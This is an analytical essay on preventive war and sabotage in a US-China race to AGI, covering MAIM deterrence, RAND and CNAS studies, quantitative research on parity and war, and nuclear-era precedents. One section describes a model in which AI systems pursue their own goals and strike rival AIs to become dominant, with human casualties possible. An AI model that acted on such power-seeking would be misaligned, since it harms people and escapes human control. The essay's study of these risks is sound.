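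The strength of several of the arguments depends on the size of the lead. Rehman and colleagues argue that a state that reaches superintelligence before anyone attacks could then block an attack. If they are right, the trailing side's threat to attack fails against the kind of leader it is meant to stop. The threat is credible only while the trailing side is close enough, or quick enough, for its attack to succeed.

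Hendrycks and Khoja would start the sabotage earlier. Their main red line is "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human help. They cite projections that recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave rivals plenty of time to stop it. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that it might take only days or weeks. In that case, even a rival that had been level a month before could act too late.

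Rehman and colleagues also argue that the threat of sabotage gives a racing state little reason to stop, because it would lose its programme either way. It may as well keep going and hope that the sabotage fails.

A narrow leader has more to lose by provoking an attack than a clear leader does. If an attack caused a 12-month delay, a leader one month ahead would end up 11 months behind, whereas it would stay roughly level if both sides agreed to stop. A leader 24 months ahead would still be 12 months ahead after the attack, so it may well risk provoking one.

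According to Hendrycks and Khoja, the threat of sabotage is useful even if it doesn't make the leader stop. The leader would have to spend money and time protecting its project, and might choose less dangerous research methods to avoid provoking anyone. If it refused to negotiate after some mild sabotage, its rivals would know its intentions were hostile and could then escalate. But escalating against a state with a long lead means attacks that delay it much longer, and these are the attacks most likely to start a war.

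MAIM also works badly when one state has hardly any AI programme. Hendrycks and Khoja concede that a country such as Russia might prefer outright preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. The leading state could not deter such a country by threatening its data centres, because it would have few worth attacking.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* says that stability would require each side to see enough of the other's progress and be able to sabotage it. It is doubtful that they could see enough, as AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues. Two nearly equal powers with exposed data centres come closest to meeting both requirements. MAIM is therefore more workable between close rivals than in a lopsided race, where sabotage is most tempting.

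Mutual deterrence might still help keep a race close. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that it would slow both sides down, since neither would want to appear to be pulling ahead. But they warn that if AI projects became well protected against cyberattacks and other covert sabotage, only missile attacks would remain as a threat, and the situation would be dangerously unstable.

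### Should a leader protect its data centres?

Hendrycks and Khoja advise states not to protect their AI projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. Mazarr recommends nearly the opposite, that the United States should hide and disperse parts of its AI infrastructure, defend them, and build spare capacity. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also favours making the AI industry resilient enough to discourage attacks.

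In the attack rule, protection raises *q*₁, the leader's chance of winning after an attack. If the clear leader in the first table kept a 70 percent chance instead of 50, the gain from attacking would fall from 40 to 20, and the trailing side would no longer attack. It would also have less reason to panic over an ambiguous report, since an attack would achieve little.

But protection takes time to build, and a rival that expects to lose its ability to interfere next year has a reason to interfere now. This is the commitment problem again. The best time to protect data centres is therefore early, while the race is close and no one has much reason to attack. If a leader waits until it is clearly ahead, it will look as if it is preparing to dominate.

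Mazarr would combine protection with a formal promise by the United States and China not to attack each other's AI projects, and with enough investment to keep the United States from falling decisively behind. Like any promise between states, this one would be hard to trust, but protection would help because a state that can't gain much by attacking has little reason to break its word.

### Can a leader promise restraint?

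A clear leader could also try to make defeat less frightening. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince other countries that it would not "trample" them, meaning threaten their survival, even if AI made this easy. Such reassurance lowers *V* in the attack rule. If the trailing side in the clear-lead example came to think trampling was half as likely, *V* might fall by half, and an attack would no longer be worthwhile.

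A leading state could reassure a rival by making a promise that it would be punished for breaking. For example, the US president could publicly vow to respect other countries' sovereignty, and would lose face by going back on it. Patell and Guest doubt that this is enough. The penalty would have to outweigh everything an aggressive government could gain from dominance, and American voters might not punish a president for deceiving a foreign adversary. Other countries usually punish a broken promise by refusing to cooperate later, but a dominant state might no longer need their cooperation.

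Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem, which closely resembles Powell's. Other countries can infer little from how the United States acts today about how it would act with far more power. Patell and Guest add a type shift problem, in which a government's aims change. A rival that trusts the current president can't be sure about the next one, or about how overwhelming power would change either of them.

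They therefore also consider "foreclosure guarantees", actions that would make trampling difficult or impossible. Fearon similarly suggests that a rising state may do well to give away or limit some of its new strength, because this can spare it a preventive attack. States that gained territory have sometimes let their rivals make compensating gains for this reason.

Some of the measures that Patell and Guest discuss need no technical breakthrough. Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how their AI systems should behave, and the government could change its rules on who may use the most powerful systems and who may authorise war. Patell and Guest regard other measures, such as systems whose abilities degrade automatically, as speculative.

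Patell and Guest admit that none of this would fully reassure a rival that was certain the United States planned to trample it. But few rivals are that certain. They may doubt that AI can give anyone a decisive strategic advantage, that the United States will get one, or that it would use one against them. They may also expect to catch up eventually, in which case restraint only has to last until then. Even modest reassurance could keep such a rival from attacking.

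What AI companies say also affects how rivals view an American lead. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers treated the abilities of Google DeepMind, a private laboratory, as an extension of American power. Katzke and Futerman point out that Amodei has called for democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority" and an "eternal 1991", the year the Soviet Union collapsed. Such statements give Beijing and Moscow reason to think the United States would use a long lead against them. They also make Amodei's later proposals for a joint slowdown less persuasive.

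### Why the trailing side might hold back

Estimates of the danger vary widely. Patell and Guest place Hendrycks and his co-authors at the high end and a RAND study by Burdette and colleagues at the low end. But the newsletter Import AI reports that RAND finds the odds highest when leaders expect AGI to bring decisive military advantages.

At present, the main restraint on an attack is probably disbelief that a rival's AI could pose a serious enough threat. Rendall and colleagues think policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they see strong evidence of it, and find it hard to imagine a government attacking a nuclear power over an activity that looks harmless. Mazarr writes that, by most accounts, Chinese experts expect a gradual competition in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model, and don't see a moment of profound disadvantage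 approaching.

But disbelief could end suddenly. Rendall and colleagues think a state would be most likely to risk war if it could see its rival's AI systems rapidly improving themselves. A trailing side that had ignored the gap for years might then have only months to decide whether to attack.

Nuclear weapons restrain the trailing side in two ways. The leader's weapons make attacking more dangerous. The trailing side's own weapons make losing the AI race less frightening, because even a much stronger rival would hesitate to invade or destroy a country that could strike back.

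The second kind of protection would disappear if superintelligence could find a country's missile submarines or shoot down all its missiles. Fearon, in the collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, doubts that it could, because even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome some countermeasures. If Fearon is right, the power shift in an AI race will probably be too small to cause a war by the mechanism in *Rationalist Explanations for War*. But the trailing government would have to believe this too, and Rendall and colleagues warn that even unjustified fears for a nuclear deterrent could make states quick to act in a crisis.

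The trailing side's third alternative to attacking is to steal the leader's work. Rendall and colleagues note that some analysts expect espionage to make any lead short-lived. In the clear-lead example, suppose copying reduces the leader's chance of winning from 90 to 70 percent, and an attack would still reduce it to 50 percent. Attacking would then gain the trailing side only 20 points more than copying, which is less than the cost of the attack. An attack might also destroy the laboratory that the trailing side is learning from.

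Better security protects the leader's advantage and keeps dangerous models away from criminals, but it also takes away the trailing side's easiest alternative to force, which is copying the leader's models. Anthropic's proposals to stop Chinese developers from copying American models could therefore make sabotage more tempting if they succeed, unless the United States also acts to reassure China.

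Even a strong preventive motive may not start a war by itself. Fearon thinks such motives usually work together with other causes, by making a government more willing to run risks in a dispute about something else. The obvious candidate is Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and which China claims as its territory. A Chinese government that would never bomb American data centres might still refuse to back down in a crisis over Taiwan if it believed American AI would leave it much weaker in two years.

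## Does the side that is ahead, or about to be overtaken, have reason to strike first?

A leader may have reason to strike first if it expects to lose its lead, even though it is already winning. The first state to build AGI will have a monopoly only until another state builds its own, and a state whose lead is shrinking may expect to be behind in a year or two. Either state expects to be weaker later than it is now, and that expectation gives it the same motive to attack that a trailing state can have.

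### Protecting a monopoly on AGI

Burdette and Demelash (2025), two researchers at RAND, think the holder of a monopoly may be the more likely attacker. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, they ask whether states might be tempted to go to war over AGI, either to secure its advantages for themselves or to deny them to a rival. They consider what continued rapid progress would mean politically, but don't try to judge whether it will happen.

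Import AI quotes the four variables in their framework: the kind of shift in power that leaders expect, how well an attack or other preventive measure would work, what the government taking it would lose, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. Conflict here includes excessive demands from a rival that has grown stronger, so a government can think it inevitable without expecting an invasion.

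Burdette and Demelash work through three scenarios and conclude that war is unlikely. But they think a state is more likely to start a war to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to keep a rival from gaining one. A later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, makes this comparison for preventive attacks rather than preventive war. This matters because a limited strike may not lead to war, and a government that believes this has less reason to hold back.

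The finding is surprising at first, because the trailing side seems to have more at stake. Suppose each state assigns a value of 100 to being the only one with AGI, 70 to both having it, and 0 to only its rival having it. A monopolist that lets its rival catch up loses 30. A trailing state that could force a tie but lets the leader gain a monopoly loses 70. If both sides' attacks were equally effective and had the same downsides for the attacker, the trailing state would have much more reason to attack.

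The monopolist can still have the stronger incentive to strike if its attacks work better. Suppose either state would lose 20 by attacking. If the trailing state's attack would lower the chance of the outcome it fears by 25 percentage points, it would gain 17.5, less than it would lose. If AGI lets the monopolist lower its own risk by 80 points, it would gain 24, more than it would lose. At 60 points it would gain only 18 and would hold back. With these invented values, the monopolist's attack has to be more than twice as effective as the trailing state's to gain as much.

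AGI could plausibly make attacks much more effective, for example by finding weaknesses in a rival's computer networks. It could also help the attacker defend against retaliation. The only state with AGI would know that it is possible and would have seen what it can do, whereas a trailing state would have to decide whether to attack based on forecasts, which many governments don't believe.

However, a monopolist has better options than attacking. It can use its AGI to build more advanced systems and stay ahead, or offer its rival some of the benefits in return for inspections. The United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and did not attack the Soviet Union.

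How long a first-mover advantage lasts also affects the two sides differently. Import AI reports that the odds of attack in the RAND study are highest when leaders expect decisive military advantages, rapid change and a lasting benefit from being first. A lasting benefit should alarm the trailing state most. A monopolist that expects to stay well ahead even after its rival builds AGI has less to protect. If sharing AGI were worth 90 to it instead of 70, the attack in the example would gain it only 8. The monopolist has most reason to attack when AGI is very powerful but easy to copy, because it then has a large advantage that is about to disappear.

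Jack Clark, who writes Import AI, infers from the study that explaining AGI's power to leaders could make an attack more likely, because leaders who don't take AGI seriously have no reason to go to war over it. He doesn't think this is enough reason to keep them uninformed. The risk also depends on how quickly AI spreads through economies and armed forces. If it spreads slowly, a state that is behind may feel it has time to catch up.

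### Can the leader attack before its rival can defend itself?

Even a powerful monopolist has to act before its rival is ready. The philosophers Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Simon Goldstein model this problem between AI systems rather than states. They assume a powerful AI pursuing its own goals would want to stop any other AI from getting in its way. In their model, an attack is any action that permanently disempowers a rival that has not yet defended itself.

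Each AI first goes through a "takeoff", the period between its creation and the point at which it can plan and carry out an attack or a defence. The second AI begins this process later, by a lag of *L*. If an attack then takes time *A* and a defence takes time *D*, the first AI can defeat the second when

$$A < L + D$$

The length of the takeoff doesn't matter because the model assumes that it is the same for both.

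Suppose an attack takes 30 days to prepare and a defence takes 20. If the first AI finishes its takeoff on day 0, its attack is ready on day 30. A rival that finishes 5 days later has its defence ready on day 25, before the attack. A rival that finishes 90 days later has no defence until day 110, which is too late. With these numbers, the attack succeeds whenever the lag is longer than 10 days.

The rule favours the first AI. The first AI wins if the lag is longer than the attack time, however quick the defence. It also wins if defence takes longer than attack, even with no lag. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's example, the lag is probably months, attacks and defences take days, and the chance that a single AI ends up dominant is at least 92 percent. They would prefer several powerful AIs, since at least some would probably share human values, but they accept that people could become casualties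 if the AIs kept fighting.

In a fuller version of the model, the second AI can attack too. It succeeds if its attack is ready before the first AI's defence, which means that *A* + *L* must be less than *D*. This makes the speed of attack very important:

| Attack time | Defence time | Lag | Can the leader's attack succeed? | Can the follower's attack succeed if the leader only defends? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
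| 30 days | 20 days | 5 days | No | No |
| 30 days | 20 days | 90 days | Yes | No |
| 10 days | 20 days | 5 days | Yes | Yes |
| 10 days | 20 days | 90 days | Yes | No |

The close race is stable when attacks are slower than defences, because neither side can win by attacking. When attacks are faster, it is the most dangerous of the four cases, because the leader is safe only if it attacks first. A leader that spent its time on defence would finish on day 20, but the follower's attack would be ready on day 15. With a lag of 90 days, the leader could still win by attacking but wouldn't need to, because it could finish its defences long before the follower could attack.

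States differ from these AI systems in ways that mostly make the leader's attack harder. A trailing state can start preparing before it has AGI. A state that was 90 days behind and began on day 5 would finish on day 25, but only if it could build the defence without AGI, which is doubtful. China and Russia also have nuclear weapons, which a leader would have to overcome before it could disempower either country. An attack on data centres usually only delays a rival, whereas a successful attack in the model ends the contest. A leader that can only cause delays may have to keep attacking, and each attack gives its rival another reason to retaliate.

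A leader therefore has the means to attack when its lead is long and the motive when its lead is short, and it may have both when a long lead is shrinking. In the example with 30-day attacks, a leader whose advantage is falling from 90 days towards 10 can still win by attacking, but it soon won't be able to, and it can see its rival catching up. A leader in this position might be more dangerous than one with a steady lead, long or short.

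### When the leader expects sabotage

The trailing side's threats of sabotage can also give the leader a reason to strike first. A leader that takes the threats seriously might launch a preemptive attack to disable the means of sabotage, even if it had no fear of losing the race. The argument for mutual assured AI malfunction, as IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* sets it out, instead ends with the United States backing down rather than risking a world war.

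*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race as a series of games between the United States and China. In the first game, which they play only once, mutual cooperation would bring the most economic growth. But whatever one state does, the other does better by sabotaging it, so both choose sabotage. This result is more pessimistic than Schelling's basic example, in which mutual restraint is also an equilibrium.

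Root then adds "wonder weapons" that might come from an AGI breakthrough, repeated play, and the possibility of a preemptive strike. Each makes the race less stable. This is unexpected for repeated play, which often helps rivals cooperate by letting them punish cheating. Cooperation becomes possible only when Root includes dangers that build up over time and threaten both states, such as misuse of AI or loss of control over it. Fudenberg and Koh's companies slow down for a similar reason.

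Root's first result holds only if sabotage benefits a side even when its rival is holding back. This is plausible in a close race, where a delay of a few months may decide who finishes first, but less plausible when the leader is two years ahead. Sabotaging a distant rival would hardly improve the leader's chances, and might provoke an attack on its own data centres.

### A leader that expects to fall behind

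The political scientist Dale Copeland argues that dominant states that fear a serious decline are usually the ones that start major wars. A rising state has good reason to wait, since it will be stronger later. A weak, declining state may want to fight but has little hope of winning. A state that is still strong but expects to weaken has both a reason to fight soon and a fair chance of success.

In Copeland's theory, the danger of war is greater when a state's decline looks deep and hard to reverse. This is likely when the state has the stronger armed forces but its rival has more people, resources or economic potential. If there are several great powers, a declining state has to be much stronger than each of the others before it attacks, because a costly war with one would leave it exposed to the rest. If there are only two, it may attack even a rival of about equal strength, since no third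 power could take advantage.

The race to build AGI is mainly between two countries, so Copeland's theory gives little support to the idea that near-equality will keep the peace. The United States could also fit the dangerous profile if it leads in AI models and chips while China has the larger population and industrial base. An American government might then see its lead as temporary and try to use it while it lasts.

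However, the theory concerns a state's overall power, and an AI lead is only part of that. The United States would still be a powerful country if a Chinese laboratory released the best model. For the theory to apply, the US government would have to believe that AI would decide the military balance and that catching up again would be very difficult. Even then, in Copeland's account, a declining state may take a harder line or provoke a crisis to try to halt its decline, rather than choose war outright, while accepting that the crisis could escalate beyond its control.

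Levy's *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War* argues that the strength of this motive depends on how fast leaders think their state is declining, how far behind they expect it to end up, how likely they think a future war is, and how they rate their chances of victory. A government can therefore have a strong preventive motive because it expects a decline that never happens.

Two leaders with the same lead can therefore have very different incentives. Suppose each is six months ahead. Each has an 82 percent chance of winning, under the earlier assumption about how a lead affects that chance. The first expects its rival to draw level and stay there, which would lower its chance to 50 percent. The second expects to fall 12 months behind, which would lower its chance to 5 percent. Suppose also that winning is worth 100 more than losing, and that a strike would preserve the lead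 but reduce the leader's payoff by 50. Only the second leader would then strike.

The decision would be harder than it looks in this example. A strike might preserve only part of the lead, and the forecast might be wrong. Mazarr doubts that intelligence about a rival's AI progress would be reliable enough to justify starting a war. But if a government waits for better evidence, the rival may be able to defend itself by then. A cautious government would still have good reason to wait, since it can recover from falling behind more easily than from a nuclear war.

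### Planning for a Chinese breakthrough

In August 2026, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, advised the US government to rehearse such a decision. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), by the former Obama administration official Jacob Stokes, assumes that AGI is imminent or already exists and examines how this would affect competition between the United States and China. It does not predict when AGI will arrive.

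Stokes divides the future into four phases: both countries are pursuing AGI, one is on the cusp of it, only one has it, and both have it. Burdette and Demelash compare attacks in the second phase, which a state would usually launch to prevent a monopoly, with attacks in the third, which it would usually launch to preserve one.

Stokes warns that the boundaries between the phases may be unclear if AGI doesn't arrive at a clear moment or if outsiders can't observe it. A leader might then be unsure whether it had a monopoly to protect, and the trailing side might not know that its last chance to interfere was passing.

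CNAS recommends an exercise in which officials would work out when and how the United States might intervene to keep China from building AGI. The United States is ahead for now, but Stokes thinks China could make a surprise breakthrough, perhaps through its strength in robotics, and the United States would then fall behind with little warning. A government that had not considered this beforehand might have only weeks to choose between accepting second place and using force.

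The possible responses range from diplomacy and espionage to cyberattacks and military strikes, including strikes before China has AGI. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, quotes Stokes's suggestion that cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". But Stokes calls bombing the most dangerous option and the one most likely to lead to war, according to a French news article, *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*. In March 2026, Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its war with the United States.

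The report drew sharp criticism in both countries. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight in Washington, warned that strikes could start a war between two nuclear powers, and called it extremely reckless to attack data centres because of how China might or might not use them in future. The Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网) took the headline of *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议袭击中国数据中心* (2026) from this criticism, and argued that competition in technology is no reason for war. It accepted that a think tank's report is not government policy, but thought that discussing such strikes openly would still poison relations.

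Guancha's headline also accused the think tank of proposing an attack, which goes too far. CNAS recommended that officials rehearse the decision whether to attack, and the exercise might well persuade them that no attack would be worth the risk. But Chinese officials can't know what American officials would learn from it. If they expect an attack as China approaches AGI, they have reason to conceal its progress, protect its data centres and possibly strike first in a crisis. The United States could reduce this danger by holding the exercise privately and using the diplomatic channel with China that CNAS also recommends.

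CNAS's own analysis gives several reasons for restraint. AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance, because a country would still have to turn it into wealth and military power, which might be expensive or fail. China's AI developers, unlike Silicon Valley's, do not have AGI as their main goal, and they may never. If China made a breakthrough and the United States had time to respond, it could try to copy the technology, and CNAS advises preparing to reverse engineer or steal it. Copying would leave the United States with less to gain from an attack, and the same would be true for China if the United States were ahead. But Stokes admits that it has been decades since American intelligence agencies were organised to steal technology.

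*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on RAND exercises that involve similar decisions and are set on the "day after" a major development in AI. Each opening scenario is both an acute crisis for American security or the economy and a sign that AI may be about to transform the world. One participant plays the National Security Advisor and leads the others in working out what the crisis means.

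In a scenario called Two Moonshots, participants urged more aggressive action if they saw an advantage in being first. People can therefore give different advice in the same crisis, depending on how much they think winning is worth. Rich Girven, also of RAND, describes such exercises as a way to get feedback in a field that is still largely speculative. They can reveal disagreements and gaps in planning, but they can't show what a president would do with real lives at stake.

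Frelinger and Mueller propose a U.S. strategy meant to avoid disaster whatever course the race takes, rather than to win the race or slow it down. The United States would make the AI industry harder to disrupt and develop ways to counter an adversary's fast-improving AI weapons. A country that could withstand a rival's breakthrough would lose less by falling behind, so it would have less reason to attack while it was still ahead.

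## What do past rivalries show about parity, superiority and war?

AGI exercises use invented crises, but political scientists can study real ones. They have data on two centuries of wars between states of every relative strength. They can also study the nuclear arms race, in which the United States began with a monopoly and was roughly level with the Soviet Union less than thirty years later.

Two old hypotheses make opposite predictions about whether equal power between rivals leads to war. One is that equal power deters war, because neither side can be confident of winning. The other is that it invites war, because both sides can hope to win. On this second view, a clear gap in power keeps the peace, since the weaker side dares not fight and the stronger can usually get what it wants without fighting.

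### Equality and overtaking

In *The War Ledger* (1980), the political scientists A. F. K. Organski and Jacek Kugler tested these ideas on the strongest powers between 1860 and 1975. They divided the years into periods of about two decades. They measured power by gross national product and counted two states as equal if the weaker had at least 80 percent of the stronger's output. The table shows how many pairs fought a major war.

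| Relative power of the pair | No major war | Major war |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal | 4 | 0 |
| Roughly equal, neither overtaking | 6 | 0 |
| Roughly equal, one overtaking the other | 5 | 5 |

Equally powerful states were as peaceful as unequal ones when neither was overtaking the other. All the wars came when one state was overtaking the other, and even then half of the pairs stayed at peace. In Organski and Kugler's power transition theory, a challenger fights because it dislikes an international order that others designed. A satisfied state can overtake another peacefully, as the United States did when its economy outgrew Britain's in the late nineteenth century.

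Twenty entries is a small sample, and one large war can account for more than one of them. But the pattern also holds in an earlier period. Between 1648 and 1815, great-power war was most likely when a challenger and its supporters caught up with the dominant power.

Organski and Kugler also found that defeated great powers usually regained their expected position within about twenty years. A state that fights to stop its decline may therefore only delay it. In an AI race, the attacker might think a delay of a few years is enough.

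### Every pair of states

Most later studies look at all pairs of states, not just the strongest states. Bremer (1992), in *Dangerous Dyads*, covered 1816 to 1965 and treated each pair of states in each year as one observation. A new war began in fewer than a hundred of the more than 200,000 observations. Bremer found that states of roughly equal power were more likely to fight. But when he considered several factors together, being neighbours ranked first among the conditions that make a pair war-prone, and the lack of an overwhelming gap in power ranked only fifth.

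Ray (2005) points out in *Constructing Multivariate Analyses (of Dangerous Dyads)* that Bremer's article is inconsistent about the direction of the effect. Its tables and conclusion imply that a large gap makes war less likely, while one passage says the opposite. Ray concludes that Bremer meant that a large gap makes war less likely. Of the eleven later estimates that Ray tabulates, eight also show less conflict between unequal states, two show no clear effect, and one shows more conflict. However, most of these studies count disputes in which a state threatened or used force, and something that makes disputes more likely does not necessarily make wars more likely.

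The results also change easily. When Bremer later added one factor, whether the world had a dominant power, the apparent effect of having a major power in the pair disappeared. Beck, King and Zeng complain in *Improving Quantitative Studies of International Conflict* that many findings in the field change from article to article. They suggest this happens because the causes of war barely matter for most pairs of countries, which have no reason to fight, but matter a great deal where conflict is already fairly likely. If so, an average over all pairs may greatly understate how much a shift in power would affect the risk of war between the United States and China.

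The link between equality and conflict may not be causal. Gibler (2017) argues in *State Development, Parity, and International Conflict* that states tend to enter the international system in regional clusters and develop under similar conditions. Neighbours therefore often have similar power, and they also have more to fight about than distant states. When Gibler controls for the conditions in which states entered the system, the link between equality and disputes from 1816 to 2001 disappears. Gibler also finds no link between equality and war.

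More importantly for AI, Gibler also finds that differences in power between states hardly change over time. These studies therefore mostly compare pairs of states that have always been close in power with pairs that have always been far apart. They contain few cases like an AI race, in which two rivals might go from level to two years apart and back within a decade.

How a gap arises also matters. *Gravitating toward War* (Hegre 2008) starts from the premise that large, powerful countries have more means and more reasons to fight. Lopsided pairs look calmer than equal ones, but the risk of conflict rises if one country becomes more powerful. An invented example shows how both can be true. Suppose the risk is proportional to the product of the two countries' sizes, and each doubling of the ratio of the larger to the smaller cuts it by 30 percent. If one of two equal countries doubles in size,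 the first effect doubles the risk and the second brings it down to 1.4 times its old level. If the other country halves in size instead, the gap is the same but the risk falls to 0.35 times its old level. An AI leader that pulls ahead by growing stronger is like the first case.

All of this depends on measuring power well. The usual measure, the ratio of two states' military capabilities, is barely better than random guessing at predicting who will win a dispute, according to *Prediction, Proxies, and Power* (Carroll and Kenkel, 2019). Carroll and Kenkel used machine learning to build a better measure from the same data. When they repeated an earlier study with it, conflict was always most likely when the state with the smallest share of the benefits had the most power.

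This fits Powell's bargaining model better than either of the old hypotheses. In the earlier example, a state with a 90 percent chance of winning could expect 72 percent of the benefits from a war. If it already has 75 percent of them, it has no reason to fight, even though the balance is lopsided. If it has only 40 percent, it will demand much more, and its rival may refuse. An AI leader that is already rich and influential may therefore be less dangerous than a poorer country that suddenly takes the lead.

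Expectations about the future matter too, as models of preventive war predict. *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* (2015) estimates each state's future chance of winning a war. When a state's expected chance rises, other states become more likely to start a war against it. This is among the most relevant statistical findings for AI because it concerns how the gap is expected to change. It can't show how leaders would react to a rise as fast as some expect from AGI.

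*Power, Parity, and Place* (2025) reports that there is still no consensus on whether equality or preponderance is more likely to set off disputes. The safest conclusion is that equality has at most a modest effect, and that the danger is greater when one rival is about to overtake the other than when the balance is stable, whether equal or lopsided.

### Arms races and escalation

An arms race resembles an AI race more closely than a fixed balance does. In 1979, Michael Wallace studied which disputes between major powers turned into war. His index multiplied the two sides' growth in military spending, so it was high only when both were arming quickly. Critics objected to the index and to his sample, which counted a world war once for each pair of countries that fought. Paul Diehl used a different measure and found no clear relationship between arms races and war.

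Susan Sample tried to settle the matter in *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation* (1997) by combining the rival measures and sets of disputes. The table compares Wallace's and Diehl's results with those from one of Sample's many tests.

| Researcher | Disputes during an arms race that became wars | Other disputes that became wars |
|---|---|---|
| Wallace | 23 of 28 (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) |
| Diehl | 3 of 13 (23%) | 9 of 73 (12%) |
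| Sample | 14 of 53 (26%) | 17 of 204 (8%) |

Sample found that arming made escalation more likely whatever measure or set of disputes she used, and removing the disputed cases from the world wars made little difference. In the test shown, an arms race roughly tripled the chance of war, but about three quarters of the disputes still ended without war.

These figures don't show that arms races cause wars. Countries arm when they expect to fight, so a bad relationship could produce both the arms race and the war. *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate* (Crescenzi and Diehl, 1998) responded to Sample by calling for tests of whether the link is direct, indirect or spurious. *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles* (Gibler, Rider and Hutchison, 2005) also identified a selection problem. A study that starts with disputes would miss any arms race that frightened two countries into avoiding disputes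 altogether.

The figures are also weak evidence of how close the rivals were, since two countries can both arm quickly while one stays far ahead. *The Outcomes of Military Buildups* addresses the question more directly, finding that mutual buildups make escalation more likely between two major powers or two minor ones, but not between a major power and a minor one. The United States and China would both still be major powers even if one were two years ahead in AI, so the finding about major and minor powers may not apply to them.

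### When nuclear powers considered striking first

The nuclear age has fewer cases but much better evidence about what leaders were thinking. The approximate warhead counts below are based on estimates by the nuclear analysts Robert Norris and Hans Kristensen.

| Year | Stronger side | Weaker side |
|---|---|---|
| 1950 | United States, 300 | Soviet Union, 5 |
| 1962 | United States, 25,500 | Soviet Union, 3,300 |
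| 1964 | United States, 29,000 | China, none before its October test |
| 1969 | Soviet Union, 10,500 | China, 50 |
| 1973 | United States, 28,000 | Soviet Union, 16,000 |

Preventive war had open supporters in the United States around 1950. In August 1950, the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, said Americans should be willing to start a war to compel peace, and President Truman's government disowned the speech. A few days later, the Air Force suspended the head of its war college, General Orvil Anderson, who had told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet Union's atomic sites in a week if ordered to. The historian Marc Trachtenberg has shown that support for preventive war was also common in private, especially in the Air Force. As late as 1953, President Eisenhower wondered in a memo whether duty to future generations might require the United States to choose the best moment for war.

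The reasons for restraint were partly moral. The government's main strategy paper of 1950, NSC-68, called a surprise attack repugnant to many Americans, and Truman told the public that preventive war was a weapon of dictators. There was also a military reason. In 1949, a committee of American officers under General Hubert Harmon studied a plan to drop 133 atomic bombs on Soviet cities. It estimated that the attack would kill up to 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent. It did not expect the attack to make the Soviet Union surrender or to do much to stop the Soviet army from advancing into Western Europe.

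The American monopoly was therefore less decisive than it looks in the table. By the time the United States had enough bombs to destroy the Soviet Union, the Soviet Union had enough to hit back. There may never have been a year when an American attack would have been both effective and safe. A state with the first AGI could be in the same position if it has few copies, or too few chips to run them at scale, while its rival still has an army and nuclear weapons.

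China's nuclear programme was a more tempting target because China had no bombs yet. In *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, the historians William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson describe how the Kennedy and Johnson administrations considered air strikes, covert sabotage and joint action with Moscow. In July 1963, Kennedy told his envoy Averell Harriman to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would act against the Chinese programme or accept American action, but Khrushchev wasn't interested.

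The following April, a State Department study by Robert Johnson concluded that a Chinese bomb would change too little to justify the political costs and military risks of an attack. He expected China to have only a small force for years and to be cautious about using it. In September 1964, President Johnson's advisers decided they would rather let the test happen than attack without provocation. China exploded its first bomb on 16 October. Here the stronger side held back largely because it thought losing its advantage would be tolerable. Officials who thought a rival's AGI would leave them defenceless might judge differently.

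Five years later, the Soviet Union considered attacking the same programme. In March 1969, Chinese troops ambushed a Soviet patrol on Zhenbao, a disputed island in the Ussuri River, although China had perhaps 50 warheads against the Soviet Union's 10,500. That August, a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked an American official how the United States would react if Moscow destroyed China's nuclear sites. The Nixon administration made clear that it would not welcome such an attack. China's leaders took the threat seriously enough to agree to border talks and, in October, to disperse from Beijing.

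Soviet superiority thus did not prevent the ambush, but it probably helped bring China into negotiations. Moscow had several reasons not to strike. It couldn't be sure of destroying every Chinese weapon, and it might have ended up in a long ground war against an enormous army. An attack could also have pushed China and the United States together. This last reason would also apply to AI, since other countries would have to decide how to treat a state that had just bombed a rival's laboratories.

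### Cuba and the years of parity

The Cuban missile crisis was the most dangerous of these confrontations, and it came when the balance was very lopsided. The table understates American superiority, because many Soviet warheads could not reach the United States. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary at the time, later said the United States had 5,000 strategic warheads and the Soviet Union had 300.

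Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba partly to narrow this gap. The Soviet Union had only a few dozen missiles that could reach America from its own territory, but it had plenty of shorter-range ones that could reach it from Cuba. This is a clear case of a trailing side taking a risky shortcut, though Khrushchev also wanted to protect Cuba from an American invasion.

When American aircraft photographed Soviet missiles in Cuba in October 1962, the Joint Chiefs of Staff urged air strikes and an invasion. Kennedy chose a naval blockade. According to McNamara, American superiority did not tempt the administration to attack the Soviet Union because some Soviet weapons would have survived and hit American cities. An invasion of Cuba would have been more dangerous than anyone in Washington knew, since Soviet forces already had about a hundred short-range nuclear weapons there. The crisis ended when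 Khrushchev withdrew the missiles in return for a public promise not to invade Cuba and a secret promise to remove American missiles from Turkey.

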